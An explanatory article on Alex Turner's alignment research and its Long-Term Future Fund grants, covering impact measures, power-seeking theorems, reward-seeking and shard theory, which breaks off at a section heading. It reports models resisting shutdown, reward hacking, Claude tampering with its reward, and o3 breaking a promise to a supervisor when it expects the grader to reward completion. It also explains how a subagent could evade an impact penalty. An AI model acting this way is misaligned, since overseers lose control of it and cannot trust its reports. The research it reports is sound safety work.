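# Alex Turner's research and the Long-Term Future Fund: impact measures, power-seeking theorems and shard theory

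## What did the 2019 grant pay for, and what did the fund's managers expect?

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, researches AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he devised a method for limiting an AI system's side effects, then proved theorems about when such systems tend to seek power. He and Quintin Pope later proposed shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have goals. He also helped popularise steering vectors, which change a network's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. He joined Google DeepMind in November 2023 and left in 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

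The Long-Term Future Fund, which spent donations on reducing long-term risks, including risks from AI, provided part of the money for the early work. It belonged to EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Between 2017 and 2026 the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals. Its managers mostly had other jobs in the fields they funded and made grants in their spare time.

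In 2026 those managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. They gave their reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other funders now make many grants in AI safety, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants that most excited them often carried legal or reputational risk for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with new staff. The managers did not pass on the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Turner's first grant is a good example of that judgement, since the manager who argued for it doubted the research it would support.

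### The application

The managers published their recommendation of $30,000 for Turner in April 2019. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had led them to reopen applications for two weeks. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants from the enlarged round, worth $875,150 in total. Six of the grants, including Turner's, were for $30,000.

Turner was then in the third year of a doctorate in computer science and supported himself by working as a teaching assistant. He asked for one or more terms of funding, beginning with the spring term on April 1, so that he could spend his teaching time on alignment research instead. The project was a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations". Agent foundations is mathematical work on what an ideal decision-maker is and how it would behave. Turner wanted a comparable theory for agents that have only small effects on the world.

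He named two topics, both from a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes. For example, a mildly optimizing machine told to make paperclips would make a reasonable number and stop, rather than turn every available resource into paperclips. Corrigibility means that an AI system lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off, without resisting or working around them.

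Turner had already designed attainable utility preservation (AUP) the previous summer. AUP is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes things so that an agent can be penalized for large side effects. In the application, he asked what equation would make a paperclip maximizer stop at a few thousand paperclips, and he argued that AUP made substantial progress towards an answer.

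### How AUP works

Turner recalls on his website, TurnTrout, the hope that impact measures would let designers get useful work out of an AI system without describing exactly what they wanted. Fully specifying a clean room is hard, but flagging actions that are obviously a big deal, such as smashing the furniture, looked easier. A rough description of the task plus a penalty for big effects might then be enough.

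This still requires a definition of a big effect. Earlier work had measured how much the state of the world changed. Turner objected that physical change is the wrong thing to measure, because a bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but matters to nobody, while the same bomb in a city ruins lives. He proposed that an event has impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want. AUP turns this idea into a calculation about the AI agent's own abilities.

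The calculation uses four standard ideas. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an environment, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, and the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. Those chances depend only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and a policy is the rule by which the agent chooses what to do. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent could collect by taking it and then acting as well as possible. Each reward function has its own Q-values, so opening a door may have a high Q-value for the goal of leaving the building and a low one for keeping the room warm.

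Designers who use AUP give the agent its task reward and also a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random reward functions with no connection to the task. For each action, the agent works out the Q-value of every auxiliary goal after that action and again after doing nothing for one step. It averages the sizes of the differences, multiplies the average by a number λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the task reward:

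AUP reward = task reward − λ × average of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| over the auxiliary goals

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The rule penalizes an action that makes the agent more able to achieve the auxiliary goals as much as one that makes it less able by the same amount. It therefore penalizes gaining power, which roughly means becoming more able to achieve many unrelated goals.

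In an invented example, an agent has to cross a room with a crate in the way. Pushing the crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, earns a reward of 1.0. Going round it takes longer and earns 0.9. There are three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Task reward | Q-value, goal 1 | Q-value, goal 2 | Q-value, goal 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
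| Push the crate | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.367 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.013 |

Pushing shifts the three Q-values by 0.6, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.367. Going round shifts them by 0.02, 0 and 0.02, an average of 0.013. With λ at 0, the agent pushes the crate because the reward is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for going round. With λ at 0.5, pushing scores 1.0 − 0.183 = 0.817 and going round scores 0.9 − 0.007 = 0.893, so the agent goes round. The agent switches at a λ of about 0.28, where the extra penalty for pushing, 0.353 × λ, equals the extra reward of 0.1. Once λ passes 67.5, the penalty for going round exceeds its reward, and the agent stays where it is. The designer therefore has to find a value between these two thresholds.

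None of the three auxiliary goals needs to be anything a person wants. Turner told Daniel Filan, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), that he had been looking for a way for an agent to stay able to do a range of things without knowing the true human goal it might eventually have to pursue. An agent that can still serve many arbitrary goals has probably not destroyed its ability to serve the right one.

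### The experiments

Turner first tested the idea in gridworlds, which are small, board-like environments where an agent moves one square at a time. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the paper he was discussing with Filan, used five of them. In each, the agent had to reach a goal square without causing a particular side effect, and each tested for a different way an impact measure can fail.

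Two of the tasks were about ordinary harm. In one, the agent could shove a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. A third task had an off-switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two time steps. An agent that disables the switch gains ability, because it stays on and can go on to achieve other things. A measure that counted only losses of ability would not penalize this, but AUP counts gains as well.

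The remaining two tasks tested which state of the world the agent's effects should be compared with. In one, the agent could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. It has a reason to do this if designers penalise differences from how the world would have turned out had the agent never acted. The vase would have broken, so saving it counts as a change, which the agent can cancel by letting it break after all. AUP makes a new comparison at each step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would count as a new change. In the last task, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the side effect to avoid was stopping it. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would have a reason to freeze everything in place. AUP doesn't penalise the agent for the pallet's progress, because the pallet would keep moving if the agent did nothing.

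Turner writes on TurnTrout that these results showed AUP working in tiny environments. It was unclear whether it would work in larger ones, where nobody can list the states or calculate every Q-value exactly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a spotlight paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of levels built on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earned reward for destroying red dots and finishing the level. The levels also contained fragile patterns of green dots, which the designers wanted the agent to leave alone, though they neither told it to do so nor penalised it for touching them. The researchers used a single random auxiliary goal. Turner reports that the trained policy avoided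 the green patterns and still destroyed the red dots.

That is an advance on the crate and the vase, since the green patterns were not part of the reward and the levels were large and chaotic, but it is still a game on a grid. The agents in both sets of tests learned by trial and error, and none could study the penalty and look for a way around it.

### An objection to the method, and Turner's later view

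In theory, an agent can get around the penalty. Turner's motivating idea was that the bomb matters because it ruins people's lives, but the formula measures the machine's own abilities. Actions that change people's lives usually change those abilities too, but an agent could build a second machine that gathers resources on a huge scale and neither helps nor hinders the first. The first agent could then achieve its auxiliary goals exactly as well as before, so its penalty would be close to zero, even though everyone else's situation had changed completely. Alignment researchers call this the subagent problem.

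Defenders of AUP can reply that it would still penalize building most helpers. An agent that builds a useful machine can normally direct it, which raises the agent's Q-values and so lowers its reward, and each of the many steps in building the machine carries its own penalty. This reply is reasonable for a clumsy agent but weaker for a very capable one, which would be good at searching for designs that leave its Q-values unchanged and needs to find only one.

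In October 2024 Turner wrote on TurnTrout that "the low-impact work has not yet mattered" for AGI, meaning AI with general abilities on a human level. In 2018–2021 he had expected AGI to take longer and to come through robotics and trial-and-error learning in simulated games, but the AI that arrived learns language and general concepts. The old worry about a robot that breaks vases while rushing to clean the floor now struck him as quaint, because a robot with a language model inside would know that its owner did not want the vases broken. It might still break one by misjudging its own movements. He thought AUP might one day help train AI agents to check with a person before doing anything drastic, but that simply asking them to check might work just as well.

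His argument resolves the concern that an agent will cause harm because it misunderstands what people want. It applies less to an agent that understands what people want and acts otherwise. A limit on impact would be most useful for that kind of agent, and the subagent problem is also most serious there.

### Habryka's case for the grant

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote the justification for the 2019 grant. The manager most excited about a recommendation customarily wrote it up, time permitting, so Habryka was probably Turner's most enthusiastic supporter on the committee, even though he had doubts.

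Habryka liked how Turner worked. On LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers talked to each other, Turner had read and reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks and asked in public what to study next. He had started on open problems long before finishing the usual recommended background reading. He wrote his ideas up clearly, sought criticism early, and had quickly made new contributions on impact measures, recently in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many other people to enter the field in the same way.

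He thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and he had spoken to other researchers who agreed. In EA Funds' *April 2019*, he asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's research direction. He thought the money might even do harm by drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing into the field some philosophical assumptions that he found dubious.

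Habryka had talked to alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted, and their excitement about AUP tipped his decision. He wrote that without them he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of this size, because he did not have time to build a picture of the field detailed enough to put much weight on his own view. This is candid, but outsiders can check little of it because he did not name the researchers or set out their reasons. The people he consulted also evidently disagreed with one another.

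Habryka also did not say what would count as success. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended three independent researchers in the same round and wrote that MIRI staff would assess the quality of their work. Habryka named no assessor or milestone for Turner. Apart from legal conditions, he required only that his grantees spend the money in some way on the project in their application. His expectations can only be inferred from his argument for the grant, which suggests that he expected little from impact measures, a good deal from Turner if Turner kept going, and some benefit from the example Turner set.

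### The grants that followed, and an outside review

Habryka's view softened within a year. In January 2020 the fund gave Turner another $30,000 for tuition and living expenses while he studied when and why AI designs seek power, the question his later theorems address. Habryka explained the decision in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), writing that he had followed the work closely and was happy with its quality. He remained sceptical of impact measures but was "substantially more open" to learning something from them, and he now believed that Turner knew where the philosophical difficulties lay. He also argued, as he had not in 2019, that an approach many people doubt is often the better one to fund, because if this researcher drops it, nobody else is likely to pick it up. He praised the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, especially in "Reframing Impact", a series of posts on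 impact and AUP.

Turner received a third $30,000 grant in spring 2021, for "formalizing the side effect avoidance problem". Habryka looked less closely this time, and wrote in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) that the case was much the same as before, that other researchers had told him they found the work valuable, and that Turner had been helping promising newcomers get started. The three grants totaled $90,000. The same grantmakers made another award in 2023, of $220,000 according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*. Turner (2022) published the formal work in his doctoral thesis, which sets out a way to quantify an agent's side effects alongside the AUP experiments.

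In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021), an outside reviewer, looked at how projects funded in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out. Of the 23 grants he included, six had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, three had fallen short of hopes, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the other six. He left out five more grants because of conflicts of interest.

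Sempere published no verdict on Turner. He kept his grant-by-grant notes private, partly to spare people a public bad review, and released only two as samples, on the video-maker Robert Miles and on a community centre in Moscow. He deliberately worked quickly, briefly searching Google and two forums for each name, so even a published rating would have been weak evidence. He did observe more generally that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to have done significantly better. This bears on Turner's case, because Turner had designed AUP, without pay from the fund, the summer before he applied.

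## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they leave open?

AUP's penalty for gaining power is useful only if agents would otherwise try to gain it, and many alignment researchers thought they would. An agent that is switched off can't do anything, so staying on helps with almost any goal, and so does having more money or computing power. This claim is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard version of it in 2012, concluding that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such advantages whatever they ultimately wanted. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. Sceptics replied that people who tell such stories are projecting human instincts onto machines.

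In autumn 2019 Turner decided that instrumental convergence should be provable, at least in a small mathematical model. The fund's second grant went towards this work. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented the results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 and acknowledges the fund's support.

### Measuring power

AUP scores changes in an agent's ability to achieve goals. POWER scores the ability that a state gives the agent in the first place, averaged over a whole range of goals:

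POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent collects if it starts in s and follows the best policy for R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the theorist chooses.

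The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and turns it into a kind of average reward per step. With γ at 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 10. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1.

Now suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one final state. Staying on leads to a junction, where the agent can choose among three others, A, B and C. The agent remains forever in whichever final state it enters, and γ is close to 1, so its discounted return depends almost entirely on that state's reward.

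There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. In six of them, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent does best by shutting down. In the other 18, it does best by staying on.

POWER gives a similar result. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the shutdown state the agent receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. At the junction it can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. POWER is therefore 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the junction. Staying on is usually better because it leads to more states, not because the calculation gives the agent a survival instinct.

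### What "most reward functions" means

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutting down is best under some order, exchanging the reward on shutdown with the reward on A makes staying on best. Different starting orders give different results, so at least as many orders favour staying on as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues proved that the same reasoning works in much larger environments, provided that the futures available to the agent after one action contain a copy of those available after another. A copy means that relabelling some states turns the smaller set of futures into part of the larger one.

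"Most reward functions" has a narrow meaning here. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its numbers to different states, like the 24 orders above. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members rank it above the alternative as below it. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and every member counts equally. According to a footnote in the paper, people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

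The theorems also assume that the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that its policy is optimal. For discount rates in general, the environment must also have exact symmetries, which the paper calls hard to satisfy. The requirement is much looser when the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, because then only the places where it can settle matter. Shutdown is one such place, and if the agent could settle in several others, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in one of those instead.

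In one of the paper's examples, walking Pac-Man into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of screens where he could end up. For most ways of assigning rewards to screens, the best player avoids the ghost, even though few of those rewards resemble the game's real score.

Turner had hoped to prove more generally that agents tend to move towards states that give them more control. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early correction, he withdrew part of his first claim because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological". The later paper includes a counterexample to the general idea, in which one route keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, and another keeps only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward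 functions, since for them the route with more POWER is a detour.

The theorems also don't show how an agent's power-seeking affects anyone else. An agent can gain POWER by unlocking a door, which need not leave other people worse off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but did not prove it, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

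### Agents that are not optimal

No practical training method finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment, so the 2021 result did not apply directly to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. They considered any procedure that turns an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into one that leads to staying on. If there are n such rearrangements for each shutdown setting, and no two ever produce the same result, then the settings that lead to staying on outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to 1.

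In the four-state example, six orders of the rewards favour shutdown. Swapping the reward on shutdown with the reward on A, B or C turns each of these into an order that favours staying on. The three possible swaps produce all 18 orders that favour staying on.

The agent doesn't have to be clever or even care about reward. One imaginary Pac-Man player, for example, reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. This player is retargetable because changing the 1 to any other number saves it, while a player that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable.

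Turner and Tadepalli then analysed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure can't get it out. A better method might learn to reach both the key in the first room and a sword in a nearby room. It would then stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which earned the larger reward. They suspected that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can train a system for many different tasks. If so, tendencies to seek power would strengthen as AI improved.

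This part of the argument is speculative, as they acknowledged. They also listed cases in which the results would not be worrying, including an AI that shares human interests and one whose decisions are not retargetable. Another weakness is that a method that can train a system towards many outcomes leaves the choice of outcome to whoever uses it, and people don't choose rewards at random.

### From counting to forecasting

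If a designer always gives shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent will shut down every time. The fact that 18 of the 24 orders favour staying on doesn't help predict what this agent will do. A forecast requires knowing how likely training is to produce each kind of agent, and the theorems don't measure this because they only count reward functions.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality, meaning that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems. Turner and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

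Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the ways of assigning values that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. The comparison may make AI seem safer than it is, since we know far more about how human upbringing usually turns out than about how training will shape a new kind of system. But that argument depends on how training works, which we can't learn by counting value assignments.

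There is also evidence that training can strongly favour a rare kind of outcome. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator on shard theory, discuss it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were criticizing a different argument, which holds that AI systems will probably become schemers, pretending to share human aims while pursuing their own, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They applied the same reasoning to a neural network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Of the functions that fit those examples, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to generalize.

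The network can reach the bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even when they are close by. This is strong evidence against treating every solution as equally likely, but it doesn't show whether training favours systems that accept being shut down.

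The count also depends on how the theorist describes the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If nine dream states replaced shutdown in the four-state example, there would be 12 final states, and entering Dreamland would be optimal for three-quarters of the possible orders. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, designers could make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. But if a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide. A defender can reasonably answer that only differences the agent cares about should count, but this requires knowing something about what the agent cares about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

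Even an agent with randomly chosen goals may be less dangerous than Bostrom feared. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study such an agent and found that it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. The third bias agrees with Turner's result. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad likewise distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity, since an agent could want the first without the second.

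In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney argues that power is a convergent goal, but that this predicts little in many situations because no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. He expects it to predict more if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Instrumental convergence would then be less informative about everyday behaviour than about the extreme cases that worry alignment researchers, which are also the hardest to test.

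### An extension to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training mathematically. They assumed that an agent learns some goal, which may differ from its designers' reward, and considered all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end might have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

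Training constrains the goal only in situations the agent has met. Krakovna and Kramar placed the agent in a new situation, from which it could never return to a familiar one, and let it choose to shut down. Because the shutdown state is also new, a goal that fits the agent's training still fits if the rewards for shutdown and another new state are swapped. If there are n other states the agent could keep revisiting, and it cares enough about the future, at least n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states the fraction is 3/4, the same as in the four-state example.

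This improves on the earlier theorems, since a good reward in training is no longer enough to rule out power-seeking. But the proof assumes that training picks at random from the compatible goals, and the addition example gives reason to doubt that. A network's 992 training sums also leave its answers to the remaining sums open, yet it tends to get them right. The proof also assumes a complete break between old and new situations, which is a strong assumption, especially if designers include shutdown in the training. Krakovna and Kramar listed both among their simplifying assumptions and called for work on how likely they are to hold.

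### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have since tested language models directly for resistance to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models tools and a task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that resistance rates differed considerably between developers' models and were highest for xAI's Grok 4.

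This looks like instrumental convergence, because a model that is switched off cannot finish its task. However, a model trained to complete tasks might remove an obstacle out of habit, without considering its future options. The differences between developers also suggest that training matters a great deal, which fits Thorstad's objection. In another experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, models acted to preserve a different model, which the theorems don't readily explain because they concern an agent's own options.

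The Qwen study used a much simpler test. A small model had to answer KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the researchers tested whether changing its internal activity could move it towards STOP without affecting unrelated answers. They cautioned that answering KEEP does not show that the model has any motive to preserve itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that much more evidence would be needed to show that AI systems will resist shutdown in ways that lead to catastrophe.

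These experiments make shutdown resistance a practical concern. They are also evidence about whether the theorems' assumptions describe real systems, though so far they have covered a limited set of models and situations. They can't confirm or refute the theorems themselves, which would still be true if every model shut down on request.

### Turner's second thoughts

In October 2024 Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but felt conflicted about the two papers. He sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop "(potentially) misleading people" into thinking that optimal policies are useful for predicting what reinforcement learning, or training by reward, will produce. His main complaint was that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal. He had come to believe that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming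 the network's goal. Elsewhere he joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, and wrote that because of this confusion he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

The papers were more careful than this suggests. The first warned that trained policies are rarely optimal and that its results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The second acknowledged the problem with reward in a footnote, but went on to suggest that advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward functions, train agents that tend to seek power. Turner's complaint is about that kind of prediction and doesn't affect the mathematics. It applies less to Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which concerns whatever goal an agent learns, but that proof still assumes that training chooses among those goals at random.

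## What is shard theory, and what did the experiments that followed it find?

Turner's complaint about his theorems comes from an argument he published in 2022, "Reward is not the optimization target". Textbooks commonly describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximize reward. Many alignment researchers took this literally and expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to want reward for its own sake, and perhaps to seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner had come to think this confused the agent with the procedure that trains it.

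### What reward does to a network

Imagine a network that chooses between two levers. The left lever pays a reward of 1 and the right lever pays nothing. After each pull, a simple training method called REINFORCE adjusts the network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves:

change in parameters = α × reward × gradient of log P(chosen lever)

P is the probability the network gave to the lever it chose. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest, and α (alpha) sets the step size. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of pulling left through the standard logistic curve and starts at zero, which makes the levers equally likely. With α at 0.4, one payout raises the chance of pulling left from 50% to about 55%. Pulling right changes nothing, because the reward is zero and so the step is too. After enough payouts the network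 nearly always pulls left.

Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The network doesn't receive it as an input and needs no concept of reward to learn from it.

Turner applied the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. Training could strengthen "do whatever gets the button pressed" only if the network were already computing something like that. The robot may later learn about the button and realise that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to press buttons, and it would then pick up less trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press the button.

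The usual reply was that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim. Selection also favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that wants reward.

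He limited the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. He also expected intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as some people do.

### Can a network learn to pursue reward anyway?

A contributor to the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* used a similar pair of levers to argue that reward can be the target. If someone swaps the payouts after training, a simple network keeps pulling the left lever. But suppose a network with a memory receives the history of its payouts and is trained by the same method, REINFORCE, while the payouts are occasionally swapped. After training, its parameters are frozen, yet when the payouts swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other. REINFORCE has no model of levers or payouts, but it has produced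 a network that tracks payouts and acts to get more of them.

So the training method alone doesn't determine what the trained network pursues. The example is weaker evidence about whether the network pursues reward, since pulling the lever that works is the same as getting reward in this task. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who later served as a guest manager of the fund, gave a reason to expect the two to differ when an agent is trained on many tasks. An agent trained on one task can rely on a shortcut such as heading for red objects. With more tasks, fewer shortcuts earn reward in all of them, so agents that aim directly at reward gain an advantage. Turner had acknowledged in 2022 that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, but noted that it would strengthen the tendency to do the rewarded tasks just as much.

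Later evidence comes from language models, which often engage in reward hacking. They earn a high score in a way nobody intended, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into a program instead of solving the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces 2025 figures from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR found reward hacking in 80% of attempts under the ordinary prompt. The rate was still 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

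People asked Turner whether this refuted him. He answered in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that they were using "reward hacking" for two different things. One is doing the task in an unintended way, such as by faking a test result. The other, which his 2022 claim concerned, is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

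He also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen those ideas from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than before, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

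In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In the first version's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second version's documents reverse these preferences.

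Each version then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and found that it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. As training went on, the model also sided with the grader more on harmless questions of coding style. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

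This doesn't meet the test Turner set for his prediction. He asked for a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. Breaking the promise finishes the task, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the model prefers. One transcript comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but the model noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones and answered 4. However, Højmark and colleagues picked that example by hand, and their method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

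Turner's narrow claim therefore still holds, but it is less reassuring than it seemed in 2022. The late version of o3 was honest mainly when it believed honesty was to its advantage. Developers can't rely on such a model when nobody is grading it, whatever its deeper motive.

### Shard theory

Turner and Pope developed shard theory in 2022 to explain what an agent ends up pursuing if reward doesn't become its goal. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. In October 2024 Turner reduced the theory to three claims.

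A trained network makes decisions using intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Shards are influences on those decisions that come to depend on the abstractions. For example, one shard might make the text more cheerful whenever the subject is cars. The network's overall behaviour comes from the combination of shards active at the time.

Turner's example is that people tend to care more about friends they can see. Suppose Ana has a report to finish and her friend Bill needs help moving a sofa. Ana learned to care about Bill mostly when he was with her, so the pull towards helping him is strongest when he is present. Say it has a strength of 3 when he asks in person and 1 when he asks by message, while the pull towards the report is 2 either way. Ana helps if he asks in person and keeps working if he sends a message.

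An agent with one fixed goal would compare the value of moving the sofa with that of finishing the report, and would reach the same answer both times unless it learned something new from seeing Bill. A defender of fixed goals can always add "Bill is in the room" to the goal, but a goal with enough such conditions merely describes what Ana does.

Shard theory was attractive for AI safety because it suggested that an AI system might not need perfect values. If concern for people were one strong influence among several, it would still affect every relevant decision. This depends on the mixture of shards lasting. Chan's December 2022 summary of the theory, a list of nine theses, included the claim that shards which plan ahead will gradually take over. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from the candy store, so that the shard for candy is never activated or strengthened.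 If one shard eventually dominates, the older worry about an agent with a single goal applies again.

### What critics said

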